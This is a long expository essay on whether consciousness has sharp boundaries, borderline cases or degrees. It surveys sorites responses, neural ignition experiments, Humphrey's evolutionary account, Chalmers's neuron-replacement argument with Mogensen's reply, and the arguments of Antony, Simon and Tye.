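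Ruspini also considers stricter rules. One replaces the sum with a product, as in the limit that Yearsley and colleagues tested, so the human and the microbe would have to be similar to at least degree 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Another uses the smaller of the two similarities, so the minimum would stay at 0.9 however long the chain became. Under this rule, "similar to degree 0.9 or more" is transitive, so no chain of such neighbours could lead from a human to something completely unlike one.

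### Contextualism

Contextualists think that what a vague word applies to changes with the context. In 1994 Diana Raffman described what happens when a speaker judges the items in a series one at a time. Suppose the speaker calls systems 1 to 5 conscious and then says system 6 is not. On Raffman's account, the speaker's standards shift at that moment, so she would now say that system 5 is not conscious either. She never puts two neighbours in different categories by the same standards. The tolerance premise seems true because we confuse it with the true claim that neighbours get the same answer when we consider them as a pair. But the sorites requires answers that stay fixed from one pair to the next.

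According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this explains what people say during such an exercise but not the paradox itself, which concerns the items in the series whether or not anyone classifies them. The objection is especially strong for consciousness. A shift in a speaker's standards may change whether it is correct to call system 5 "conscious", but it does not remove any experience that system 5 has.

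In a later theory, Raffman holds that a vague word has many permissible stopping places, even in a single context. Going down through the ages from 90 to 50, one person may stop calling people "old" at 70 and another at 65, and neither makes a mistake. That seems right for "old", but if two biologists disagree about whether snails feel pain, each thinks the other is wrong, not that they have chosen different stopping places. These theories may explain why the tolerance premise is attractive, but they give no reason to think that experience is graded.

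### Where the borderline cases begin

In the supervaluationist example, system 4 is determinately conscious and system 5 is a borderline case, although they are as alike as any other neighbours. Someone who cannot believe that consciousness stops between two such systems will find it just as hard to believe that determinate consciousness stops there. The borderline region doesn't seem to have a sharp start, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. It produces another sorites: if one system is determinately conscious, so is its neighbour, and after ten steps the microbe is determinately conscious.

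Adding more categories doesn't solve the problem, because dividing systems into conscious, borderline and nonconscious replaces one sharp boundary with two. Infinitely many degrees of truth don't obviously help either. With the scores above, only "system 1 is conscious" is completely true, even though system 2 could be another clear case. If we raise the scores of systems 2 to 4 to 1.0, there is still a sharp boundary after system 4, the last system for which the claim is completely true.

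Some philosophers respond by making their theories vague as well. Supervaluationists can say that it is vague which ways of drawing the line are acceptable. Michael Tye describes his three categories in language that is itself vague. Mark Sainsbury thinks that vague words have no boundaries of any kind, and compares falling under one to being drawn towards a magnetic pole. Epistemicists can accept more hidden boundaries. If they apply the margin for error again, systems 1 and 2 are the only ones about which we can know that we know.

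Higher-order vagueness is awkward for strong gradualism, which needs the premise that determinately conscious and determinately nonconscious systems are never neighbours. The premise is consistent, since systems 5 to 7 can lie between the two groups. But if we believe it because such a small difference could never change a system's status, we should also deny that the difference could turn a determinately conscious system into a borderline case. That would again imply that the microbe is determinately conscious. Strong gradualists need a reason that rules out a jump from one clear status to the other without ruling out every smaller change in status.

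### What is left of the gradualist argument

The case for weak gradualism assumes only a limit on how much consciousness can change at each step, not the tolerance premise. Small changes can add up, so the case doesn't imply that the microbe is conscious. The sorites objection therefore doesn't refute this part of the argument, which still needs evidence that consciousness comes in amounts and that the limit is low.

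The claim that there are borderline cases of consciousness needs different support, and Schwitzgebel argues for it by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp boundary, or there are borderline cases, and he rejects the first three options. His main reason for rejecting a sharp boundary is that most naturalistic theories base consciousness on something graded. In some theories, a mental state is conscious if enough other processes in the brain can use it, and nothing in those theories determines exactly how many are enough. His argument allows that a small difference could matter. If a theory did determine an exact threshold, the close resemblance between the systems on either side of it would be no objection.

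## Whether consciousness could begin at a sharp point along the chain

Schwitzgebel's argument by elimination supports borderline cases of consciousness only if eliminativism, panpsychism and a sharp boundary, which he calls saltation, all fail. These four options cover every possibility, because if some things are conscious and others are not, the boundary between them is either sharp or not.

Panpsychism removes the boundary only if every combination of particles is conscious, including an electron in your thumb together with one in a distant star. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in your body would belong to perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. He expects most panpsychists to reject this result, and those who do must still say whether the boundary is sharp.

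Eliminativists face a similar question. They may reject phenomenal consciousness because they think the idea includes false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial or that we can't be wrong about it. Schwitzgebel offers them a substitute, "quasi-consciousness", which is whatever scientifically acceptable psychological property standard examples of conscious states have and standard examples of nonconscious states lack. Some systems have this property and others don't, so its boundary is also either sharp or vague. An eliminativist could still avoid this question by denying that any such property exists.

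### Theories that base consciousness on something graded

Schwitzgebel surveys scientific and philosophical theories to support his claim that consciousness has a graded basis. Dennett compares consciousness to fame within the brain, and according to global workspace theory, it depends on how widely the brain shares information. Even jellyfish and snails use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements, but it is unclear whether that amounts to a workspace.

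On other theories, animals are conscious if they can learn in certain flexible ways, or if they can link two events separated by a delay. Learning can be more or less flexible, and an animal's memory can bridge longer or shorter delays. Attention and the ability to represent one's own states also come in degrees. Even having a brain has borderline cases, because nervous systems can be more or less centralised.

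The survey shows that current theories don't specify a threshold, but it doesn't show that none exists. Water freezes at a specific temperature, even though someone who knew only that it hardens when it gets cold enough could not have named that temperature.

### A sudden transition

Schwitzgebel uses freezing as one example of how consciousness might begin sharply even though its basis is graded. Water cools for a long time without changing much and then turns to ice. Similarly, a wooden beam bends slightly more with each added kilogram and then snaps. He calls the view that consciousness begins this way the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View.

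He first points out that water and beams pass through intermediate states when examined closely. This is a problem for people who believe in a sharp boundary because they find borderline consciousness inconceivable. They can't allow it even for a millisecond. Unless consciousness depends on a quantum jump, its boundary would have to be sharper than that of the biological process that produces it.

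He then presents a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that one can suddenly cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness begins in the same way, then memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity should all change together whenever it begins. The evidence suggests that they don't always do so:

- Waking up changes many things quickly, but people already have experiences when they dream.
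- The start of REM sleep, the stage with the longest and most complex dreams, isn't the start of experience either, because people often report dreams from other stages.
- Some people seem to be conscious under general anaesthesia, and different brain networks change at different times as it takes effect.
- No one has found a moment in the development of a fetus or infant when everything changes at once.
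- Living animals have roughly a continuum of abilities, with no clear gap between those that show all the signs of consciousness and those that show none.

The alternative is that consciousness begins suddenly while little else changes. Schwitzgebel objects that consciousness would then no longer vary with the process that is supposed to explain it. He also objects that our tests would fail to detect it and that it would have almost no effect on what anyone thinks or does.

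This is a strong argument against the claim that every onset of experience resembles freezing. Schwitzgebel accepts that most onsets may still resemble it, because he needs only some exceptions. But the first two examples show only that we had the wrong moment for the onset. Even if dreaming can begin outside REM sleep, it might still begin suddenly.

### Ignition in the human brain

The best evidence for sudden onsets comes from experiments with stimuli so faint that people notice them only some of the time. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel until the brain amplifies one piece of information enough for it to enter a network that links distant regions. This step, called ignition, lets the person report the information and use it in decisions. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of theories, describes late, sustained brain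 activity as the supposed sign of ignition.

Average responses can't show whether ignition is sudden. If the average response rises steeply as a sound becomes easier to hear, every trial might be producing a slightly stronger response, or more trials might be producing a strong response while the rest produce none. Measuring how much the trials vary can distinguish these possibilities. If a fraction p of trials produce a response of 1 and the rest produce 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0 when all the trials are alike and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly split. A sudden onset should therefore make responses vary most near the threshold of hearing.

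Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for this peak. They played French vowels in continuous noise to 20 people while recording electrical activity from 64 scalp electrodes. The vowels ranged from very hard to fairly easy to hear. In one session, participants identified each vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale. In another, they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

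Near the threshold, the audibility ratings formed two clusters, one around 0% and one above 50%. All 20 participants' ratings varied most there. During roughly the first quarter of a second after a vowel began, the variation in brain responses either stayed about the same or increased as the vowels became easier to hear. After that, it peaked near the threshold. The same vowel also produced late activity on some trials and not others when people had no task involving the sounds, so preparing an answer can't explain the split. In those sessions, Sergent and colleagues could predict from the late activity what people said they were conscious of when asked at random moments.

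This is good evidence that one faint sound can produce two very different responses. But some responses could still fall between the two clusters, and Schwitzgebel cites other experiments in which some did. The participants were also conscious throughout, so only their experience of a vowel began suddenly. Even if each ignition is sudden in a human brain, the capacity for ignition could vary by degrees between species, because brains differ in how far activity can spread and how long it can last.

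A larger experiment has since raised doubts about what ignition does. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate consortium reported a test whose predictions it had agreed in advance with supporters of both theories. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible stimuli that stayed on for different lengths of time. Supporters of global workspace theory expected ignition when a stimulus disappeared as well as when it appeared, but the consortium generally found none at the disappearance. (Integrated Information Theory also did badly, because the back of the brain did not show the sustained synchronisation that its supporters expected.)

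According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), insensitive measurements can't explain the missing ignition, since the same frontal sites responded strongly when the stimuli appeared. The ignition may instead be missing because people don't always consciously notice a disappearance that is irrelevant to their task. The *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), which plans tests on monkeys and mice, makes no strong workspace prediction about disappearance for this reason, and suggests that the responses might again form two clusters. Because the consortium's stimuli were all easy to see, its result doesn't contradict what Sergent and colleagues found near the threshold. The result does make it less certain that frontal ignition accompanies every change in a person's experience.

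### Humphrey's line between species

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that an all-or-nothing process also separates conscious from nonconscious species. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, allows that conscious species may differ in how conscious they are, but he holds that there is a categorical distinction between them and species with no experience. His explanation is a series of evolutionary steps:

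1. A simple sea creature reacts to light, salt and pressure with different wriggles.
2. Its descendants control these reactions centrally and keep a copy of the commands. By monitoring what it is doing about a stimulus, the animal gains a record of what is happening to it.
3. The outward reactions stop being useful, but the commands continue inside the brain, where they now target the map of the body that receives signals from the senses.
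4. This creates a feedback loop. Activity in the loop can settle into an attractor, which is a pattern that keeps recreating itself.

Humphrey believes that a special kind of attractor gives sensations their felt quality, and that such attractors are all or nothing. He suspects that they first appeared about 200 million years ago in warm-blooded animals, which would make mammals and birds conscious but not frogs, lizards, lobsters or octopuses. Nerves conduct signals about 5% faster per degree Celsius of warming, so warming a brain from 15°C to 37°C nearly triples their speed. This shortens the delay in the loop and helps the activity keep going.

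Humphrey bases part of his case on blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. After surgery on his visual cortex, a patient known as DB could guess the position and shape of objects in the area where he said he saw nothing. Humphrey had earlier worked with Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex another researcher had removed. Seven years later she could run around obstacles and pick up peanuts. Humphrey assumes that she had no visual sensations. Frogs use the same ancient visual pathway that remained in Helen, so he infers that there is nothing it is like for a frog to see.

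This argument relies on one similarity between Helen and a frog, and the difference between them may matter more. Helen had lost a part of the brain that normally works with the old pathway. A frog's brain evolved without that part, so the pathway may do more for a frog than it did for her.

Humphrey's theory implies that the arrival of consciousness had large effects, unlike the position that Schwitzgebel criticises for making consciousness unimportant. Humphrey expects conscious animals to seek sensations for their own sake, to have a lasting sense of who they are and to understand what others feel. He finds signs of these traits in chimpanzees, dogs and parrots but not in lobsters, lizards or frogs. He admits that no single sign is conclusive, and calls his evolutionary account "something of a try-on".

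Even if Humphrey is right about living animals, the boundary among their ancestors may not have been sharp. He suggests that experience might have taken a few hundred generations to arrive, rather than arriving "in a flash". That is fast for evolution, but each animal would still have been very like its parents. If the attractor was all or nothing, some animal may have been the first to have it, but if it took shape over several generations, some animals may have been borderline cases. Mammals and frogs would be just as different today in either case.

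### A minimal first experience

Consciousness could begin at a sharp point with only a minimal amount of experience, as in Godfrey-Smith's weak gradualism. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, after the comparison between being conscious and having money. He asks us to imagine a visual field that shrinks to a tiny grey dot, which then disappears. We wouldn't expect the first such dot in evolution to have changed an animal's behaviour much, so the lack of a large, sudden change is no objection to this view.

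Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard can see in considerable detail, so if it has visual experience at all, we would expect that experience to be more than a dot. It would also be odd for a lizard to be conscious without any visual experience. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, whose senses are far from minimal. In 1996, Chalmers extended similar reasoning as far as the thermostat, which distinguishes only "too cold" from "okay".

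Anyone who thinks consciousness begins with a single speck of experience must either accept something close to panpsychism or say that some fairly complex animal has only one speck despite its rich senses. If consciousness requires an animal to represent its own states, there would have to be an animal whose only such representation is something like "I exist". Human transitions into and out of sleep don't support the view either, because the states involved seem too complicated to contain exactly one speck.

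The objection assumes that if an animal has any visual experience, it has roughly as much as its visual abilities suggest. Blindsight gives some reason to doubt this, since DB could detect shapes he did not experience. If experience requires a special circuit, such as Humphrey's feedback loop, the first version might have handled only one kind of signal, perhaps a warning of injury, while the rest of the animal's perception remained nonconscious. This is speculative, and DB's brain was damaged, but this possibility makes a complex animal with very little experience less strange than Schwitzgebel suggests.

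The view also requires experience to come in amounts, so someone who thinks that a detailed experience involves no more consciousness than a simple one can't appeal to a minimal amount. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that anyone certain that borderline consciousness is impossible could turn his argument around and conclude that the naturalistic theories he relies on are false.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

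The choice between a sudden and a gradual change also arises when silicon chips replace a person's neurons one by one. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues in detail that experience would survive. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.) He defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same kind of experience. By functional organisation he means the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of.

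Chalmers starts by supposing that the principle is false. There could then be a silicon system, Robot, that has the same functional organisation as he does but no experience. The replacement series runs from Chalmers, who is watching a basketball game and sees the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, to Robot. Every system in the series behaves the same way.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron with a chip could remove a person's entire field of experience. Swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth would switch the experience on and off. One could even replace the neuron piece by piece, until changing a few molecules removed the experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law contains the kind of jump it would require.

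If experience faded instead, a system halfway along the chain, called Joe, would see pale pink where Chalmers saw bright red, and hear the roaring crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe would still describe the colours as vivid, and if beliefs depend on functional organisation, he would believe what he said. Experience also fades when we fall asleep, but then our abilities decline with it. Joe would be alert and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious.

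In Searle's version of such a case, the patient knows that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did, so nothing in the system could correspond to the patient's new belief that he is going blind. People with some kinds of brain damage do insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

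Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument, because it doesn't rely on a tolerance premise. He considers the possibility that consciousness fades gradually, and rejects it only because Joe would then be so badly mistaken about what he is experiencing. He is right about this difference, so his argument depends on how well rational beings know their own experiences.

His argument against a sudden disappearance is easier to question. He accepts that a small change can have a large effect in some physical systems, but says that the affected quantity still passes through intermediate values. Mogensen discusses a reply that Sebastián and Martínez made in 2024. They imagine that the vividness of an experience, H, changes over time according to this equation, in which L depends on the number of active neurons:

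dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H stops changing when the right side is 0. This is always true at H = 0. If L is at least −¼, it is also true when:

H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2

As long as L is above −¼, a vivid experience can remain stable. Its level drops to √½, or about 0.71, as L falls to −¼. If L falls any further, the only stable level is 0. Two neighbouring systems in the series could therefore settle at very different levels, one near 0.71 and the other at 0, although the equation contains no jumps.

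Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows such an equation, and that H still passes through every value in between on its way to 0. The lack of evidence is a serious problem. But the intermediate values belong to one system as it changes over time, so they don't fill the gap between two systems that have already settled. The example therefore shows that a smooth law could allow an abrupt difference between neighbours in a chain.

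Chalmers also argues that Robot couldn't have different experiences from his own, an argument that has to address how small differences add up. Suppose he sees an apple as red and Robot sees it as blue. He divides the series into stages by replacing a tenth of the brain at a time, and claims that ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. If he had both versions of the relevant tenth in his head and switched between them, the apple would appear to change colour back and forth, yet he would notice nothing even while paying full attention.

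The small number of stages matters because replacing one neuron at a time might make every change too small to notice, even though the first and last colours were obviously different. According to Mogensen, Chalmers once thought a version of this argument was stronger than the one about fading, but has since changed his mind.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen thinks there is a third possibility besides fading and sudden disappearance. In this scenario, it is indeterminate halfway along the series whether Joe has the original, vivid experience of the game, but determinate that he has no other experience. Further along, he determinately has no experience at all. No one at any stage determinately sees pale pink while believing it is bright red.

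Joe may still say that he is definitely conscious when he is a borderline case. But anyone who thinks Robot has no experience already accepts that Robot would say the same. Chalmers bases his claim about self-knowledge on what we observe in conscious beings, and there are no agreed borderline cases that could support a similar rule about Joe.

The reply needs to explain why the original experience is the only one that Joe could have. Mogensen considers the view that experience is a kind of brain activity, just as water is H₂O. On this view, each overall experience is a pattern of activity that connects many groups of neurons across the brain. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern, but makes it less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is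 indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

The order in which surgeons replace the neurons could be a problem for this view. Suppose they start with all the neurons that carry visual information. One might expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his hearing, in which case he would be wrong when he said he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the activity that carries sounds is conscious only as part of the overall pattern. This is a form of holism, the view that the parts of an experience depend on the whole. Joe therefore both sees and hears if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and otherwise does neither.

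This does not imply that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex have no experience. The overall pattern in their brains lacks the visual information that the chips still supply in Joe.

Holism is controversial. On Victor Lamme's theory, for example, activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. A person might be unable to notice or report an experience that depended only on this local activity. Mogensen points out that Lamme's theory would therefore also weaken the claim that rational beings generally know what they are experiencing. Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism, with some reservations.

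Epistemicists can't use the idea of an indeterminate experience, since they think even "brain activity" has an exact boundary. They must say that replacing one particular neuron ends a vivid experience. Mogensen argues this isn't as strange as it sounds. Suppose someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing becomes fainter, but it never describes paler socks. Similarly, an experience might deteriorate while still presenting the game as bright and loud. Joe probably wouldn't notice, because we usually focus on what our experiences present and rarely on anything else about them.

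The reply works as a defence for people who already believe that consciousness is a form of brain activity, but it gives no independent reason to believe this, and the comparison with the statue may not persuade anyone else. Whether a mixture of bronze and gold counts as bronze seems to be a question about a word, but whether Joe sees the game does not seem to depend on what we call a brain. Mogensen would answer that nearly every mainstream physical theory gives consciousness a vague basis, so insisting that there is a sharp fact about whether Joe sees the game comes close to assuming that those theories are wrong.

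In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen concluded that we should be less confident that anyone can build a conscious AI, because Chalmers's argument has important weaknesses. He left open how much less. He was sure that consciousness has vague boundaries, but wavered on whether he believed in holism.

He did not claim to have shown that silicon systems can't be conscious. Even if the argument from neuron replacement succeeds, it applies only to machines with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being. It would show that an exact functional copy of a human brain would be conscious, but not whether a computer program with a different organisation was.

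## Whether there can be borderline cases or degrees of consciousness

A brain that is half neurons and half chips can be a borderline case of consciousness only if such cases are possible, and many philosophers think they are not. We can easily picture a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but there seems to be no middle state between there being something it is like to be a snail and there being nothing it is like. When we try to imagine how a middle state would feel to the snail, we imagine either some experience or none. Faint experience is still experience, and intermittent experience is either present or absent at any given moment. Schwitzgebel feels the force of this objection, although he believes in borderline cases.

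Drowsiness doesn't seem to be a borderline case of consciousness either. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers accepts that someone can be only partly awake while an anaesthetic takes effect, but insists that there is determinately something it is like to be partly awake. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, points out another difference between "conscious" and ordinary vague words like "bald". We expect science to find out whether octopuses are conscious, but nobody expects research to discover exactly how much hair a man must lose to become bald.

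The intuition may come partly from the examples people choose. Birch has written that it is absurd to suppose that it is indeterminate whether a cat feels. He thinks Godfrey-Smith would reply that this seems absurd because cats are clear cases, and that the same idea is less absurd for many invertebrates. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have tried to replace the intuition with arguments that would cover invertebrates too.

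### Antony's argument from competence

Antony's argument is about our concept of a conscious state. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), he sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that this concept cannot meet some of them. Schwitzgebel's account of the argument comes to this:

1. Anyone who is competent with a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
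2. To conceive of borderline cases, one must be able to represent a series from a clear non-case to a clear case in which some part or property changes gradually, as the amount of hair does between a bald man and a hairy one.
3. Conscious states have nothing that could play the part of the hair.
4. So we cannot conceive of borderline conscious states, and the concept of a conscious state is sharp.

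Antony supports premise 3 by going through the candidates. Having a point of view guarantees consciousness, so it can't be present in the early, nonconscious part of the series. Brain structure can change gradually, but it is not part of the concept of consciousness, since materialists and dualists share that concept but disagree about how brains relate to experience.

The concept of consciousness could be sharp but mistaken. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if the concept is both sharp and correct, then common versions of materialism and dualism that link consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false. Someone confident in one of these theories could infer that the concept is incorrect.

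Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, agrees with Antony's conclusion but criticises his argument. If the series in premise 2 needs only some feature that all its members share, the requirement is trivial, since they all exist. If it needs a feature that explains why each member is or is not a borderline case, the requirement may be so strict that even "bald" fails it. Premise 3 is also open to doubt, because someone might hold that conscious beings must by definition be functionally complex without holding that complexity guarantees consciousness. Complexity could then be the feature that the series for "conscious" needs, as hair is for "bald".

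### Simon's demand for a positive characterization

Simon's own argument starts from how speakers recognise borderline cases. In a room full of European men of ordinary size, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches is a borderline case of "tall". Competent speakers who believe he is that height ought to hesitate over whether he is tall, or take whatever other attitude suits a borderline case. Stating his height therefore shows why he is a borderline case, whereas calling him "borderline tall" only says that he is one. Simon calls a description that shows why a positive characterization. His argument also involves zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically just like us but with no experience.

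1. Every borderline case of every predicate has a positive characterization.
2. From purely physical or functional facts, plus all the norms for using our words, nobody could deduce that anything is not determinately a zombie.
3. From a positive characterization of a borderline case of consciousness, plus those norms, one could deduce that the case is borderline, and therefore not determinately a zombie.
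4. So no purely physical or functional description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of consciousness.
5. No other description is one either.
6. So there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

Premise 2 is a stronger version of the claim that zombies are conceivable. Simon defends it by saying that few norms of usage connect physical words with words for experience. Someone could master both vocabularies and still not be able to work out from a complete description of a brain whether its owner feels anything.

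To support premise 5, Simon examines the descriptions of borderline consciousness proposed in the literature. The description "It is vague whether she feels pain, and she definitely feels either pain or nothing" only moves the problem from consciousness to pain. Descriptions of someone gradually falling asleep, or listening to quieter and quieter sounds through headphones, are compatible with an exact cut-off that nobody can find. He admits that no general principle rules out every other description, and that new words might one day let us describe a borderline case.

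He also makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter and that consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If that view is right, concepts of these hidden natures might reveal borderline cases.

### Imagining what a borderline state is like

Schwitzgebel thinks we find borderline consciousness inconceivable because we want to know what it would be like, and that question has no determinate answer. Anyone who succeeds in imagining an experience has imagined a clear case. He compares our demand to refusing to believe in a shade between green and blue until it matches a sample of pure green. He also compares it to a schoolchild rejecting imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep, which is the wrong test for numbers that are consistent and useful.

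With the right theory of consciousness, we could describe borderline cases from the outside. Suppose we knew that a brain with a workspace of size X was determinately conscious, that one of size X − 1000 was determinately not, and that nothing changed suddenly in between. We could study workspaces of size X − 360 and X − 742 and gradually get used to the idea of borderline consciousness.

This convincingly explains the trouble with the snail, but it does not quite answer Antony's argument. Premise 2 requires a series in which something changes gradually, and we can arrange men by how much hair they have without imagining what it is like to be bald. Antony had also considered the reply that the limits of introspection make the boundary seem sharp. He answered that such limits would not show that the boundary is vague, and then, according to Schwitzgebel, went back to asking what borderline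 states are like.

Schwitzgebel's better reply is that we may not be fully competent with the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people could identify gold and living things but had a poor grasp of the range of possible cases. They might have thought that lead shades into gold and that life has a sharp boundary, when the truth is closer to the reverse. This reply meets the argument because Antony assumes that we are competent when he draws his conclusion. Antony himself allows that our concept might become graded as we learn more, as the concept of life did.

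Against Simon, Schwitzgebel says again that a failure to characterise borderline cases doesn't show that there are none. This objection overlooks that Simon already allows for ignorance. Speakers may disagree about whether a mixture of three-quarters water and one-quarter lookalike liquid is a borderline case of water, even if the mixture has a positive characterisation that some of them fail to recognise. Premise 1 is about what makes a case borderline, so a critic has to reject that premise rather than appeal to our ignorance.

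Materialists have a reason to reject premise 1. Simon considers the hypothesis that consciousness is neural oscillation at roughly 40 cycles per second, and a creature whose brain is a borderline case of oscillating at that rate. He accepts that, given suitable logical principles, the creature would be a borderline case of consciousness. But he denies that this description is a positive characterization, because the borderline status follows from the logic of the description and not from norms about how to use "conscious". If the hypothesis were true, premise 1 would therefore imply that no such creature could exist. It would be more reasonable to give up premise 1 than to conclude from it that no brain could be a borderline case of oscillating at that rate.

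### Hall's reply

Geoffrey Hall also rejects Antony's and Simon's arguments, but Schwitzgebel describes Hall's criticism as very different, relying mainly on the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. Papineau mentions this criticism in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, where he writes that vagueness in consciousness might "percolate upwards" and prevent definite knowledge of borderline cases.

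Suppose that it is never determinate that a system is a borderline case of consciousness, because the borderline region has no clear edges. Since nobody can know something false, if someone determinately knew that system 6 was a borderline case, then system 6 would determinately be one. So nobody determinately knows of any system that it is a borderline case. It does not follow that every system is either determinately conscious or determinately not conscious.

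Nagel observed that we can imagine a conscious state sympathetically, by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. Papineau argues that a state closely resembling a borderline conscious state would presumably be borderline conscious too, so an attempt to imagine it in this way would at best be a borderline success.

On these descriptions, Hall's approach challenges Antony's first premise, because competence should not require a kind of success that vagueness rules out. But the illustration about knowledge proves too much on its own, since it would apply equally to baldness, and we can easily imagine men who are borderline bald. The point about sympathetic imagination explains the difference, because we can imagine thinning hair without becoming slightly bald ourselves. Neither point refutes Simon, whose first premise could be true even if nobody ever knew that a particular case was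 borderline.

### Looking for examples

Baldness differs from consciousness in another way. One clearly bald man can be closer to the borderline than another because he has a little more hair, but two conscious states may seem equally far from being nonconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that some vague categories are like this. Cars, bicycles and buses are all plainly vehicles, and none is closer to the borderline than the others, but a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case. Alternatively, a conscious state that is less vivid, or available to fewer processes in the brain, may be closer to the borderline.

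Some borderline cases might occur in people who are wide awake. Most people see an image that stays on a screen for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, and most do not consciously see one that lasts 30 milliseconds. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw the image. If consciousness is closely connected with the ability to report, an image that someone can report when asked in one way but not in another might be a borderline case. The hum of a refrigerator that nobody is attending to might be one too.

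Such examples don't prove that consciousness has borderline cases, because a sharp cut-off could always lie hidden among them. The philosopher Michael Tye once used a tone fading into silence as an example, but he now says that the listener is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence. Schwitzgebel argues from the graded basis of consciousness that borderline cases probably exist, but he doesn't commit himself to any particular example.

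### What follows if consciousness is sharp

People who reject borderline cases still have to say what happens along a chain from a human to a particle. Philip Goff's answer is panpsychism. His argument is aimed at dualists who accept transparency, the claim that the concept of consciousness reveals what it is for something to be conscious. He also holds that vagueness lies in language, so if "conscious" were vague, it would have several possible precise meanings. Given transparency, anyone who had the concept could discover those meanings just by thinking. Reflection doesn't seem to turn up any, so Goff concludes that it is never vague whether something is conscious. Consciousness must then either stop at an exact point in the chain or continue all the way down, and he prefers the second option.

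Schwitzgebel doubts that transparency has this implication. Someone can know that gold is essentially the element with 79 protons without knowing how to classify every odd case, such as a nucleus whose protons are somehow held at intermediate distances. Similarly, someone might grasp what consciousness is and still be unable to list the ways of making the word precise. The argument's last step can also be rejected, because someone convinced that consciousness has no borderline cases could accept an exact boundary instead.

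Perkins also sees a conflict between dualism and vagueness, but he counts it against strong forms of dualism. He argues that these forms can't accommodate borderline consciousness, whereas physicalism can, and he thinks there is good initial reason to believe in borderline cases.

In a 2021 book, Tye presents the problem as a paradox. He argues, much as Schwitzgebel does, that consciousness must have borderline cases if it depends on physical states. But we cannot conceive of a borderline case, and Tye thinks the best explanation is that consciousness is sharp.

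Tye's solution combines a property that has no borderline cases with an arrangement that can have them. The property, which he calls consciousness*, is a bare "what-it's-likeness" with no content, and every fundamental particle has it. It passes to the states of a larger system only if those states represent something and are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Rocks and trees have no poised representations, so they are not conscious, although their particles are conscious*. Tye compares this to a play, which may not be elegant as a whole even if each act is.

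Tye's critics interpret the last part of this theory in different ways. Schwitzgebel takes him to allow that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right arrangement, and therefore whether it is conscious. But then there are borderline cases after all, and they are no easier to conceive of than before. Papineau, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, takes Tye to hold that consciousness* either passes to a state or does not. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is poised, so it would be arbitrary for one borderline state to receive consciousness* while a nearly identical one did not. Tye objects to ordinary physicalism and Russellian monism because of the same kind of arbitrariness. On either reading, his theory adds a new basic property of matter and still faces the original difficulty.

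Papineau would escape the paradox by giving up the claim that consciousness is sharp. Like Muehlhauser, he compares consciousness with life. Nineteenth-century believers in a vital force would have denied that anything could be a borderline case of life, and the belief that consciousness is sharp might likewise come from a dualism that we should drop.

Tye replies that the cases differ, because there never was a vital force, but it would be absurd to discover that there never was any experience. Papineau answers that we could discover that experience lacks the extra, nonphysical element people associate with it, without discovering that experience doesn't exist. This seems right if examples such as tastes and dreams fix what "experience" means, because the examples would still exist whatever their nature turned out to be.

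### Degrees of consciousness

Simon rejects borderline cases but allows that experience can be more or less intense, which fits Lee's point that a property can come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary. According to Páleník (2024), in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, we can speak of degrees of consciousness only if some of the variation in our experience is variation in consciousness itself, and not just in perception, attention or memory, and if that variation can be ordered.

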